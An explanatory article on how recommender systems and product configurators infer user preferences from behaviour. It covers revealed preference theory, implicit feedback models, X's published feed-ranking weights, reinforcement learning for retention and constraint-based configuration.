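# Inferring user preferences from behaviour in recommender and configuration systems

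## What the systems observe and what they are meant to find out

Inferring preferences from behaviour means using what people do to estimate what they want, without asking them. Recommender systems and configurators both do this. A recommender system selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. A configurator helps a user assemble a product or a set of settings from parts that must fit together. Car makers have configurators on their websites, as do many sellers of kitchens and computers. Both kinds of software start from a record of actions, and their estimates affect what the user sees next. The basic idea comes from economics, as do most of the objections to it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases.

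### Two records

The table gives an invented but ordinary evening on a video app.

| Entry in the log | Obvious reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20:02: searches for "dripping tap", watches a nine-minute repair video to the end | Likes plumbing videos | Has a dripping tap, and by tomorrow will have fixed it |
| 20:14: skips a comedy clip after three seconds | Dislikes the comedian | Saw the clip last week |
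| 20:15: taps "like" on a concert clip after twenty seconds | Enjoys the music | Has a friend in the band |
| 20:20: plays a documentary to the end | Enjoys documentaries | Left it running while cooking |

The log data cannot distinguish the middle column from the right-hand one. *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, by Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, makes the same point about viewing time in general. Users may view an item for a long time because they are interested, have trouble understanding the content, or are distracted.

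A buyer using a car configurator picks an electric estate car and adds a tow bar. The maker does not offer the tow bar with the small battery, so she switches to the large one. When the total passes her limit, she removes the heated seats she had added. She keeps the default wheels, saves the design and closes the window. Most of her choices are more deliberate than the viewer's, but they still leave her preferences uncertain. Her choice of the large battery is evidence that she wants to tow something, but only weak evidence that she cares about range. Removing the heated seats shows that they were worth less to her than their price, though she may still have wanted them very much. She may like the default wheels, or she may never have opened that menu.

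Most of these entries are implicit feedback, which is behaviour interpreted as evidence of preference although the user did not offer it as such. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". The information scientists Oard and Kim classified observable behaviour by what the user does with an item: examining it, keeping it for later, referring to it or annotating it. A later extension added creating something of one's own. Jannach and colleagues add that implicit and explicit feedback form a continuum. A "like" on a news article is an explicit judgement of the article but also implicit evidence of the user's interest in its topic. A user may also give a film four stars mainly as a personal reminder, so even a rating may not really be meant for the system.

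Operators seldom look at single log entries and instead combine them into measures of engagement, which is users' interaction with items or with the service, such as clicks, replies and time spent. A service that claims to serve its users has to find out user value, meaning how good an item is for the user by the user's own considered judgement, and logs do not record this. Retention, meaning whether users come back to the service over a stated period, is also a behavioural measure, but it takes longer to observe. It can diverge from engagement, since a person may watch for three hours one night and delete the app a few days later.

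Operators measure the effect of a change to their service with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares an outcome the operator has chosen. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the change. However, the test measures the effect only on the chosen outcome. If a test shows that starting the next video automatically adds ten minutes of viewing a day, the operator knows that the change caused the increase, but not whether viewers were glad of the extra viewing.

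### Revealed and stated preference

Economists define precisely how an action reveals a preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods, x, when she could have afforded another, y, reveals a preference for x over y. If p is the list of prices at the time and p·x is the cost of x at those prices, then buying x reveals a preference for it over every y with p·x ≥ p·y. A revealed preference is thus one that an observer attributes to a person based on what she chose.

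Samuelson added a test to this, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person has revealed a preference for x over y, she must never reveal a preference for y over x. Suppose that in the first week apples cost 1 euro and pears 2 euros, and a shopper buys two apples and four pears for 10 euros, although four apples and two pears would have cost her only 8. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two pears for 10 euros, although her earlier basket would have cost 8. She fails the test because each week she turned down the other basket when she could have afforded it, so no single ranking of the two baskets accounts for both purchases.

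Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) later extended the test to chains of choices. If the choices put x above y and y above z, they must never put z above x. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. Afriat (1967) dealt with the realistic case of a finite list of purchases. He proved that a slightly relaxed form of the strong axiom holds exactly when some utility function fits the purchases. A utility function gives each bundle a number, and it fits if no bundle the person could have afforded has a higher number than the one she bought. The theorem shows when such a function exists, but not what in the person's life, if anything, the numbers measure.

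Economists have wanted different things from revealed preference theory. According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, its original purpose was to free the study of consumer choice from subjective mental states such as utility and preference. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes his goal as being able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. The operator of a recommender who only wants to predict the next click can treat a "preference" as a compact description of past clicks, without considering the user's mental state. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the behaviourist position. Its opponents, the mentalists, hold that preferences are states of mind, that choices are actions, and that many choices depend on beliefs as much as on preferences. An operator who says that the service gives people what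 they want is making a mentalist claim, and accurate prediction of clicks is not enough to support it.

A system can instead ask users what they prefer. Their answers, called stated preferences, can reveal things that no choice could, such as a wish for a kind of programme that the app does not carry. However, Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, observe that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. Jannach and colleagues note that many users rate a film for its quality, although knowing whether they enjoyed it would be more useful for recommendations. They therefore suggest that behaviour may sometimes be a more reliable guide than what users report.

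The best-known objection to revealed preference, from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, concerns motives. His standard example is the last apple in a bowl. In the encyclopedia's version, a dinner guest called Erna can take the apple or have nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. This breaks the weak axiom, since she picks the apple over nothing in one case and nothing over the apple in the other. But both choices make sense because she likes apples and does not want to appear greedy. Osmani concludes in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that a reversal of choice need not be a reversal of preference, because what a choice means depends on the menu and on the person's reasons, and a list of choices does not include the reasons.

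Perfectly consistent behaviour can also come from different motives. Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where one acts because one thinks one ought to, whether or not it brings any satisfaction. The viewer who liked the clip of a friend's band may have done so from either motive, or because the music was good. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen objected that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his view of what should be done and describe what he actually does. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

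*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) shows how easily the claim that choices reveal preferences can go from trivially true to false. A man who joins a riot against the government reveals that he would rather riot than not. He may not want a change of government, though, because he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous not to. Similarly, a viewer who watches a video reveals that she preferred watching it to stopping, but not whether she values such videos. Some economists have tried to repair the theory from within. In *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives*, Silva-Leander and Seth (2017) generalise Samuelson's model to people who choose from moral as well as self-interested motives. Such a generalisation supports Sen's point, because it needs assumptions about motives that nobody can observe.

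### Five premises

Inferring what someone wants from a log of their behaviour requires five premises in addition to consistent choices. Designers of recommenders and configurators often leave these premises unstated.

1. The user considered the alternatives. An action is evidence for one thing over another only if the other thing was on offer and the user noticed it. Samuelson's shopper faced a price list, and the prices settled what else she could have bought. A log supports the same reasoning only if it also records what was on the screen, and even then the user may not have looked. Someone who buys a sandwich at the till without walking to the back of the shop has not turned down the soup there.

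2. The action expresses what the user values. This is where Sen's objection bites: the user must have acted for the sake of the item, and must be someone who would stand by the action on reflection, which is not true of every impulse. A man who buys a fishing rod for his brother's birthday may have no interest in fishing.

3. The action is not a message aimed at the system. The inference treats behaviour as a by-product of the user's getting on with something else. Once people know that their actions affect what they will see later, they can act for the sake of that effect. A woman who enjoys celebrity gossip may scroll quickly past a gossip video because she does not want her feed to fill up with them.

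4. The preference existed before the user saw the options. Otherwise there was nothing for the choice to reveal. The encyclopedia reports the view of some authors that people construct their overall preferences at the moment when someone elicits them, so that the context and the framing of the question help to determine the answer. A diner with no opinion about wine reads the list and settles on the middle-priced bottle; a list with other prices would have given him another "preference".

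5. The system does not alter the preference. A thermometer that warmed the patient would be a poor instrument, and a recommender can be in that position, since it supplies the experiences from which tastes develop. Ashton and Franklin point out that with software which keeps learning from its users it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. A listener may be indifferent to a song until a playlist has served it to him every morning for two weeks.

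The premises do not all fail in the same way. When a shopper overlooks an option, buys a present or scrolls past something for tactical reasons, there is still a preference behind the action, and a better reading of the evidence might recover it. But when people form the preference while looking at the options, or the software changes it, the operator first has to decide whether the preference before or after counts, and more careful measurement cannot settle that question.

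### Why firms rely on behaviour all the same

Recommender systems infer preferences from behaviour mainly because behavioural data is plentiful. Every visit produces some, and an operator can in principle record every mouse movement. Ratings are sparse by comparison. Jannach and colleagues observed in 2018 that some popular items on Amazon had many ratings while most of the catalogue had none, and that in some domains, such as suggesting friends on a social network, users usually cannot give ratings. A recommender that relied on explicit ratings alone would have little or no data on most of its items.

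Observing behaviour also requires no extra effort from the user. Rating an item takes time and thought, the user may see no benefit from it, and a single number on a coarse scale is an awkward way to express an opinion. Jannach and colleagues cite a study of search systems in which users with complex tasks preferred implicit feedback because they were concentrating on the search. They suggest that the same may be true of online shopping, while people looking for entertainment may be more willing to rate items.

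Implicit feedback has some known weaknesses. It is often positive only, since a purchase suggests liking but the absence of a purchase does not establish dislike. Actions also differ in how strongly they indicate a preference, so a designer has to decide how many product views are worth one order. Engineers can work on both problems through the methods they use to turn these signals into predictions.

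More behavioural data helps with some failures of the premises but not others. One shopper buys a fishing rod as a present and another buys a tent, but over a million orders such accidents largely cancel out, and the remaining pattern is informative about people who fish. More data does not remove errors that skew everyone's behaviour in the same direction. If the next video starts automatically for every viewer, viewing times rise across the whole service, and a million more logs will make the estimate of people's interest more precise but no more accurate. To detect such an error, the operator needs evidence from outside the log or an experiment that switches the feature off.

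## How a recommender turns behaviour into a ranking

A large recommender chooses a few dozen items out of millions, usually in well under a second, so engineers split the work into stages. The service logs what users do. When someone opens the feed, the system retrieves a few thousand candidate items, and a model predicts how that user would respond to each one. A formula turns the predictions for each item into a ranking score, the system sorts the items by that score, and a final set of rules rearranges the result. The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a useful main example because the company has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023.

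### Logging and retrieval

A log starts as timestamped events, such as a video appearing on screen at 20:14:03 and leaving at 20:14:06. Engineers decide how many seconds make a view and whether a fast scroll counts as a rejection, and the models are trained on the results. Mistakes at this stage affect the feed. According to Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste*, a Romanian news report, X's iPhone app recorded viewing time on videos twice, so a four-second pause would have counted as eight. Elon Musk, who owns X, apologised and said he expected the fix to reduce the number of poor videos in people's feeds. He did not say how long the fault had lasted or how many users it affected.

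Even with an accurate log, a recommender's designers must decide which actions to count. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article on X's code, reports that X uses a person's negative reaction to a post for ranking only if the post had appeared in their home feed. If a group of people open a post from a link in a chat and all report it, their reports should not affect recommendations in the same way as reports from people who saw it in their home feeds.

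Retrieval then narrows millions of posts to a number that a slower, more accurate model can handle. In the description that accompanies its code, X (2026) names two main sources. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. A two-tower model, which is a pair of neural networks, finds posts from everyone else. One network converts the user's details and past actions into a list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector, and the other converts each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. The slower model never scores a post that fails to get through retrieval, even if the user would have liked it.

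### Two founding methods

That total, the dot product of two vectors, comes from an older method called matrix factorisation. The method starts with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every item, with most cells empty. It gives each user u a vector x and each item i a vector y, chosen so that the dot product x·y comes close to the known entries. The dot products then provide estimates for the empty cells. If a user's vector is (0.9, 0.2) and a film's is (1.0, −0.3), the estimate is 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84. Nobody decides beforehand what the positions in a vector stand for. Users with similar histories end up with similar vectors, and so do items with similar audiences.

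The method became popular for predicting star ratings, where an empty cell is simply unknown. Behavioural logs are harder, because they contain few clear negatives. If engineers fitted only the cells with activity, every known entry would be positive and the model could do well by predicting that everybody likes everything. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, solved this by separating preference from confidence. Let r be the amount of behaviour, for example how many times a user has watched a programme. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is c = 1 + αr, where α is a constant. The method then minimises

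Σ c (p − x·y)² + λ (Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

where the first sum runs over every pair of user and item, including all the pairs with no activity. The second part, with its constant λ, keeps the vectors small so that they do not fit accidents in the data. Hu and colleagues found that α = 40 worked well. At that value a viewer who has watched a programme twice has a preference of 1 with confidence 81, so an error on that programme costs 81 times as much as the same error on a programme she has never watched. With the item vectors held fixed, the best user vectors have an exact solution, and the reverse is also true, so the computer alternates between the two until the values settle.

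Under this scheme, more viewing raises the model's confidence that a viewer likes a programme, but not its estimate of how much she likes it. If she has never watched a programme, that counts as weak evidence that she doesn't like it, although she may never have heard of it. Hu and colleagues worked with data from television set-top boxes, which had the same problem as the documentary left running during cooking. They knew from how people use televisions that a set can stay on one channel for hours with nobody choosing anything, so they gave less weight to later programmes in an unbroken run on the same channel.

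A year later Rendle and colleagues (2009) proposed *Bayesian Personalized Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, which drops the attempt to estimate each cell. A recommender only has to put items in the right order, so their method learns from pairs. For a user who chose item i and did not choose item j, it maximises

ln σ(score of i − score of j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

summed over many such pairs, minus a penalty on large parameters. The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the user prefers i to j. If i leads by 2 points, σ is 0.88. If i trails by 1 point, σ is 0.27. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs in the wrong order get most of the correction. The word "Bayesian" refers to the penalty, which has the same effect as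 a prior belief that the parameters lie near zero.

The resulting scores have no unit. Adding 100 to every score for one user leaves the differences unchanged, so the method can rank ten films without indicating whether the user would enjoy any of them. It also relies heavily on the assumption that the user considered the alternatives. In its basic form, it draws j at random from all the items the user has not chosen, including items the user was never shown. Correcting for what users saw requires further methods.

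### Models that read a history in order

Matrix factorisation compresses a person's whole history into one vector and ignores the order of events. Last night's repair video counts as much as one from two years ago. A sequence model reads the actions in order and predicts what comes next. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, did this with a transformer, the kind of neural network on which large language models also run. Its central operation, attention, gives each past action j a weight:

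a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q·k_m / √d)

Here q is a vector for the position the model is working on, k_j is a vector for past action j, d is the number of entries in each vector, and the denominator sums over every past action m that the model uses. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of information about those actions. When the candidate is a concert clip, earlier concert clips may receive most of the weight and the dripping tap almost none, even though no engineer has written a rule about either topic.

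Large services have since built much bigger models on this principle. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., 2024), from Meta, describes a model that processes sequences of user actions much as a language model processes text, scaled to 1.5 trillion parameters. In 2025 the Chinese video service Kuaishou introduced *OneRec*, which merges retrieval and ranking by generating a list of videos directly. Kuaishou reported a 1.6 per cent increase in watch time, which is a gain in engagement but not necessarily in value to users.

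X has kept the separate stages. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released earlier. Phoenix takes in the user's history and the candidate posts, and its designers blocked attention between candidates. The predictions for a post therefore don't depend on which other posts are in the same batch, so the system can store and reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, gives the storage time as 180 seconds. That would explain why a feed often looks the same after a quick refresh.

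X says it has removed all hand-engineered features and most heuristics from the system. According to the newsletter post *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the 2023 version had hundreds of such features. An engineer could inspect a feature such as "number of replies to this author in the past month" and judge whether it made sense. Phoenix stores the corresponding knowledge in trained parameters, which are much harder to interpret. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code will bring clarity, partly because the Grok model's role in choosing posts is unclear.

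Phoenix predicts a separate probability for each of many actions. The May 2026 description lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, following the author, tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August the number was about sixty, on the blog post's count. The usual way to train such a model is to take posts that users have seen, set y to 1 if the user performed the action and to 0 if not, and minimise

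−[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

where P is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.9 for a like that never came costs 2.30, and a prediction of 0.1 would have cost 0.11. If the training works, then among posts with a predicted like probability of 10 per cent, users like about one in ten. Anyone with the log can check that. These numbers have a meaning of their own, unlike the scores from Bayesian personalised ranking, so a formula can combine them.

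### X's formula and its weights

The formula is a weighted sum:

ranking score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Desirable actions have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. Twitter used the same form in 2023, when it first released part of its code. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted and incomplete, but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. The explanatory page *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists weights that came out that year, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* adds −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

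The code for the new system appeared in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 January and quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. Readers could follow the structure, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that it was still unclear how the system valued one post over another. On 15 May X added a script that runs retrieval and ranking from end to end, and a small pre-trained version of Phoenix for people to try. The May description gives the formula but not the values of the weights. Antipov reports that X first published the production weights on 13 August, in a configuration file.

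| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback | −74 (one combined prediction) | −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting, −31.2 for blocking |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The August file also gives a repost a weight of 1 and copying a post's link a weight of 20, forty times the weight of a like.

Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld from the release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so as not to help people evade them. An anonymous inventory of the release, *What's missing*, lists Phoenix's trained parameters and the advertising auction among the omissions. If that is right, an outsider can recalculate a score from given probabilities but cannot obtain the probabilities X computes for a real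 user. The published weights may also go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* examined the 2023 formula and warned that platforms often adjust such weights.

The weights in X's August release multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has collected. Soon after the release, many people divided 234 by 0.5, the sizes of the weights for a report and a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov writes that X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. The developers put the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a viewer's probability of liking a post is P and that of reporting it is P/1000, the like adds 0.5P to the score and the report subtracts 0.234P.

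### One set of predictions, two orders

Suppose that the model has made these predictions for one user and two posts:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Probability of negative feedback | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 − 0.0005 × 74 = 0.050 + 0.0675 − 0.037, or about 0.08. Post B scores 0.020 + 0.405 − 0.222, or about 0.20. The user is less than half as likely to like post B and six times as likely to reject it, but it ranks higher solely because the user is more likely to reply to it.

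The August 2026 weights reverse the order if all the negative feedback is "not interested" taps. Post A then scores 0.050 + 0.025 − 0.0216 = 0.053, and post B scores 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.1296 = 0.040. The margin is small, and because blocking has a smaller negative weight than "not interested", post B would come first again if every rejection were a block.

Both rankings use the same predictions about the same user, so if users act as predicted, that confirms the probabilities but doesn't show which set of weights is better. With the other 2023 weights unchanged, post B ranks above post A only if the weight on a reply is greater than 8.6. The log can't show whether it should be, because that depends on how much a reply benefits the user compared with a like, and the log records only that people replied.

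Choosing the weights involves a judgement about what matters, not only technical considerations. X's developers explain the weights partly by frequency, since a rare action needs a large weight to influence the total, but frequency alone does not determine the numbers. If an engineer chose weights that made likes and replies contribute equally on average, that would mean deciding that all the replies on the service together matter as much as all the likes. An operator could also try several sets of weights in an A/B test and keep the one that brings back the most users, but someone would first have to choose retention as the goal. If part of the score is trained on survey answers, someone must still choose the question and decide how much the answers should count.

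X's treatment of replies is an example of this judgement. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* covers research on the feeds of 715 American users. One of the researchers, Ziv Epstein, noted that replies made up under 7 per cent of interactions but weighed far more in the ranking than likes. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that attract attention by making people angry), and that X had since boosted its weight for posts by friends. According to the blog post on the August code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when an original post comes from someone whom the user follows and who follows the user back. If posts A and B both came from such friends, their scores would be 0.13 and 0.49. The log records an angry reply to a stranger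 and a joke to a friend as the same event, but people at X decided that the second was worth more. Bier also claimed that ragebait had fallen steeply as a result, but that claim is X's and not a finding of the study.

Opinions about viewing time differ in the same way. The Knight Institute's analysis describes the apparent absence of viewing time from the 2023 formula as welcome, because people cannot help staring at some things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula includes it at 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. In October Musk announced models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), the effect on users' feeds is still uncertain.

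### Adjustments after the sum

After scoring the posts, and before the feed is final, X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, because someone who posts eight times in a morning may have several high-scoring posts. Antipov gives the settings as a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. These fit the percentages in the blog post if the multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, where k is the number of that author's posts already placed. With this multiplier, the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third keeps about 44 per cent, and none falls below 25 per cent.

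X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. This can change the order of two posts with close scores. With the August weights, if the user followed the account that posted B but not the one that posted A, A's score would drop from 0.0534 to 0.0401, just below B's 0.0404.

A further step reduces repetition among neighbouring posts. The blog post identifies the method as a determinantal point process, which assigns a value to a whole set of items. In its usual form, two items with quality q₁ and q₂ and similarity s have a joint value of q₁²q₂²(1 − s²). This value is highest when the items are unrelated (s = 0) and falls to zero when they are identical (s = 1), whatever their quality. X applies the step only to roughly the top 150 posts and sets the balance between scores and variety at 0.65, where 1 would count only scores and 0 only variety.

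Other adjustments serve authors and advertisers. X may lift a post by an author with under 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place so that some people see it. According to the blog post, the system selects 50 posts and shows 35. The extra posts make up for any that a final safety check removes, and the software that places advertisements may reorder the posts again so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones. A post's place in the feed therefore reflects several aims besides the user's estimated preference, which matters when the next round of training treats a click on the top post as evidence of what that user wants.

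### Ranking for the long term

X's published formula scores each post by the user's predicted response to that post. A service may care more about what happens later, for example whether the user comes back tomorrow. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this problem. The system observes a state, here the user's history so far, takes an action by showing something, and receives a reward, which might be minutes of viewing. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that maximises the expected return

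G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a viewer would watch a comedy clip for 10 minutes or a documentary for 8. Her expected viewing time at the next visit is 20 minutes after the clip and 30 after the documentary. A system that ranks by immediate viewing time picks the clip. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and counting only the next visit, the clip's return is 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 and the documentary's is 8 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, so reinforcement learning picks the documentary.

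Learning such values is much harder than predicting a like. There are about 10^30 ways to fill ten places in order from a thousand candidates, and no service can learn the value of every list. Ie and colleagues (2019) at Google addressed this in *SlateQ*, which they tested on YouTube. They assumed that the user picks at most one item from a list, and that only this item affects the reward and the user's later state. The long-term value of a list is then the sum, over its items, of the probability that the user picks the item times the long-term value of her picking it. The system can learn the long-term value of a pick for single items. However, the assumption wrongly treats a headline as harmless if it irritates someone who never opens it.

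Another difficulty is that the training data come from earlier systems, which chose what people saw. Chen and colleagues (2019) had to reweight such logs to correct for this when they trained a policy for YouTube. Delay adds to the difficulty, because if a user watches sixty videos in an evening and returns three days later, the log does not show which of them brought her back. Cai and colleagues (2023) nevertheless trained a policy at Kuaishou directly on retention, aiming to shorten the time between visits.

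A longer horizon can correct some of the errors that come from ranking by the next response alone. A misleading title may get a user to click but make them less likely to come back, and only a system that takes later visits into account can learn to avoid it. But minutes and visits are still behaviour, and someone has to choose the reward and the discount factor, just as X's engineers have to choose the weight of a reply. With γ = 0.1 in the example above, the clip would score higher, by 12 to 11. A system that maximises return also gains from anything that increases the reward it gets from the user's later behaviour, which can include changing what the user wants.

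## How a configurator works out what a customer wants

A configurator usually has only one session to work with, so it relies more on asking than a recommender does and uses behaviour mostly to fill gaps in the customer's answers. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, note that methods which learn from behaviour often need a lot of data before they support firm conclusions about a person. A video service can record hundreds of choices by one person in a week, but a laptop maker may see the same customer once in four years, and by then both her needs and the products have changed.

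The product on offer also differs. If a laptop has ten components and each comes in five versions, there are 9,765,625 combinations. Nobody can list and rate them all, and many would not work. Scoring each component separately does not solve the problem, because the highest-scoring disk may not fit in the highest-scoring case. Salinesi, Triki and Mazo (2012), in *Combining configuration and recommendation to define an interactive product line configuration approach*, point out that ordinary recommendation techniques can handle large numbers of options but ignore the constraints between them.

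### Variables, domains and constraints

*An Overview of Recommender Systems and Machine Learning in Feature Modeling* (Felfernig, Le and colleagues, 2021) defines a configuration task as a triple (V, D, C). V is a set of variables, one for each decision. D gives each variable a domain, the values it can take. C is a set of constraints, some from the maker and some from the customer. A configuration gives each variable a value so that all the constraints hold. The software treats "no mini-notebook has a 320 GB disk" and "I want Ubuntu" the same way, although only the second is evidence of what the customer wants.

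Salinesi and colleagues use Dell's laptops as their example. The variables are the product range, operating system, hard disk, optical drive, weight class, memory, processor and price band. An imaginary customer asks for an ultralight mini-notebook costing 400 to 800 dollars, with Ubuntu, a 320 GB disk, a CD/DVD burner, 2 GB of memory and an Intel Atom processor. The request breaks two constraints, since the mini-notebook comes with neither that disk nor that burner.

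Many configurators prevent such requests by constraint propagation. After each choice, the software removes from the other menus every value that can no longer be part of a valid product. If the customer starts by choosing the mini-notebook, the 128, 250, 320 and 500 GB disks disappear, and 160 GB is the largest one left. If she then picks 160 GB, her choice isn't evidence that she would have turned down 320 GB. When propagation leaves a single value in a menu, the software fills it in, so the log entry is no evidence of her taste. The operator can at least use the constraints to work out which values were available to her at each step.

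### When requirements conflict

A customer with an impossible request needs to know what she would have to give up. Engineers call a set of requirements a minimal conflict if no product satisfies all of them but dropping any one would make the rest possible. The Dell request contains the conflicts {mini-notebook, 320 GB} and {mini-notebook, CD/DVD burner}. A diagnosis is a set of requirements whose removal makes the rest possible, so it must include at least one member of every conflict. If the customer had asked for only these three things, she could drop the mini-notebook, or keep it and drop both the disk and the burner. Both diagnoses are minimal because neither contains a requirement that she could keep after dropping the others.

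Given her full request, the first repair requires the customer to drop more requirements. The constraints that Salinesi and colleagues list exclude Ubuntu and the Atom processor from all five of the other ranges they name, so if she gives up the mini-notebook to keep the disk and burner, she must also give up Ubuntu and the Atom. She would then lose at least three requirements, compared with two if she dropped the disk and burner.

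Software can find a minimal conflict by testing the requirements one at a time. It removes each requirement and puts it back only if the others no longer clash without it. The requirements left at the end form a minimal conflict. Felfernig and colleagues refer to faster methods, including Junker's QuickXplain algorithm of 2004, which needs fewer tests because it divides the list into halves.

Salinesi and colleagues repair the request by looking for similar products. They estimate that about 2,240 configurations resemble the request, try four of them and discard two that break other constraints. One of the remaining two differs from the request only in its 160 GB disk and Blu-ray drive. The other also replaces Ubuntu with Windows XP, halves the memory and has an even smaller disk. It is further from the request wherever the two differ, so if a configurator offered both, the customer's choice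 would reveal little about her preferences.

Ranking repairs by how many requirements they drop treats all requirements as equally important. Felfernig and colleagues instead rank repairs by utility. In their survey software example, a user wants the basic licence and A/B testing, which the basic licence excludes. Each feature has one score for simplicity and another for productivity, and this user weights simplicity at 0.8 and productivity at 0.2. The advanced licence with A/B testing scores 0.72, and the basic licence without it scores 0.82, so they recommend dropping A/B testing.

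However, the example overlooks that the same user has also asked for multimedia questions, which the basic licence excludes too. Keeping them adds 0.3 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.44 to the score of the advanced licence. This raises it to 1.16, above the basic licence's 0.82, and reverses the advice.

The scoring rule could also give this user a poor recommendation even if she stated her weights perfectly. Every feature adds a positive amount, so a configuration with an extra feature always scores higher than the same configuration without it. Felfernig and colleagues expect users who value simplicity to prefer fewer features, yet their formula gives her the fullest of three valid configurations, which scores 2.76 points against 2.32 and 1.76 for the others.

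### Learning from earlier customers

Customers often lack the knowledge or the time to decide on every feature. If a seller has kept records of earlier sessions, the configurator can suggest what similar customers chose. Felfernig and colleagues measure similarity as

sim(a, b) = features on which a and b agree / features both have decided

In the example, the current user has decided on three features, all related to the licence, and has chosen the basic licence. Two of the three earlier users agree with her on all three features, which gives a similarity of 1, and the third agrees on one, which gives 0.33. The two closest matches both left out A/B testing, so the method suggests she do the same.

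But those two users had the basic licence, which excludes A/B testing, so their configurations are no evidence that they did not want it. The suggestion does no harm while the rule stands. If the seller later allowed A/B testing with the basic licence, a method trained on the old sessions would still recommend leaving it out. A designer can avoid this by learning only from choices that the constraints left open.

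A configurator can also use these records to help choose its next question. Felfernig and colleagues compare the order in which users made their decisions. In their example, an earlier user went through the licence options in the same order as the current user and then turned to the types of survey question, so the configurator asks about those next. The order of the questions can also affect users' answers.

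Collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's choices from those of similar users, may also suggest a value that the constraints forbid. The software can test each suggestion before showing it, but that takes time. Felfernig and colleagues describe using the predictions to set the order in which the constraint solver tries values. The solver then returns only valid results and tends to reach the popular values first.

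### Critiquing

Some people find it hard to state requirements in advance but easy to react to an example. In critiquing, the system shows a complete product and the customer says what she would change, for example "like this, but lighter". The system then proposes another product. Pearl Pu and Boi Faltings combined the method with constraint programming in 2004, so that the customer's comments could guide a search limited to valid products.

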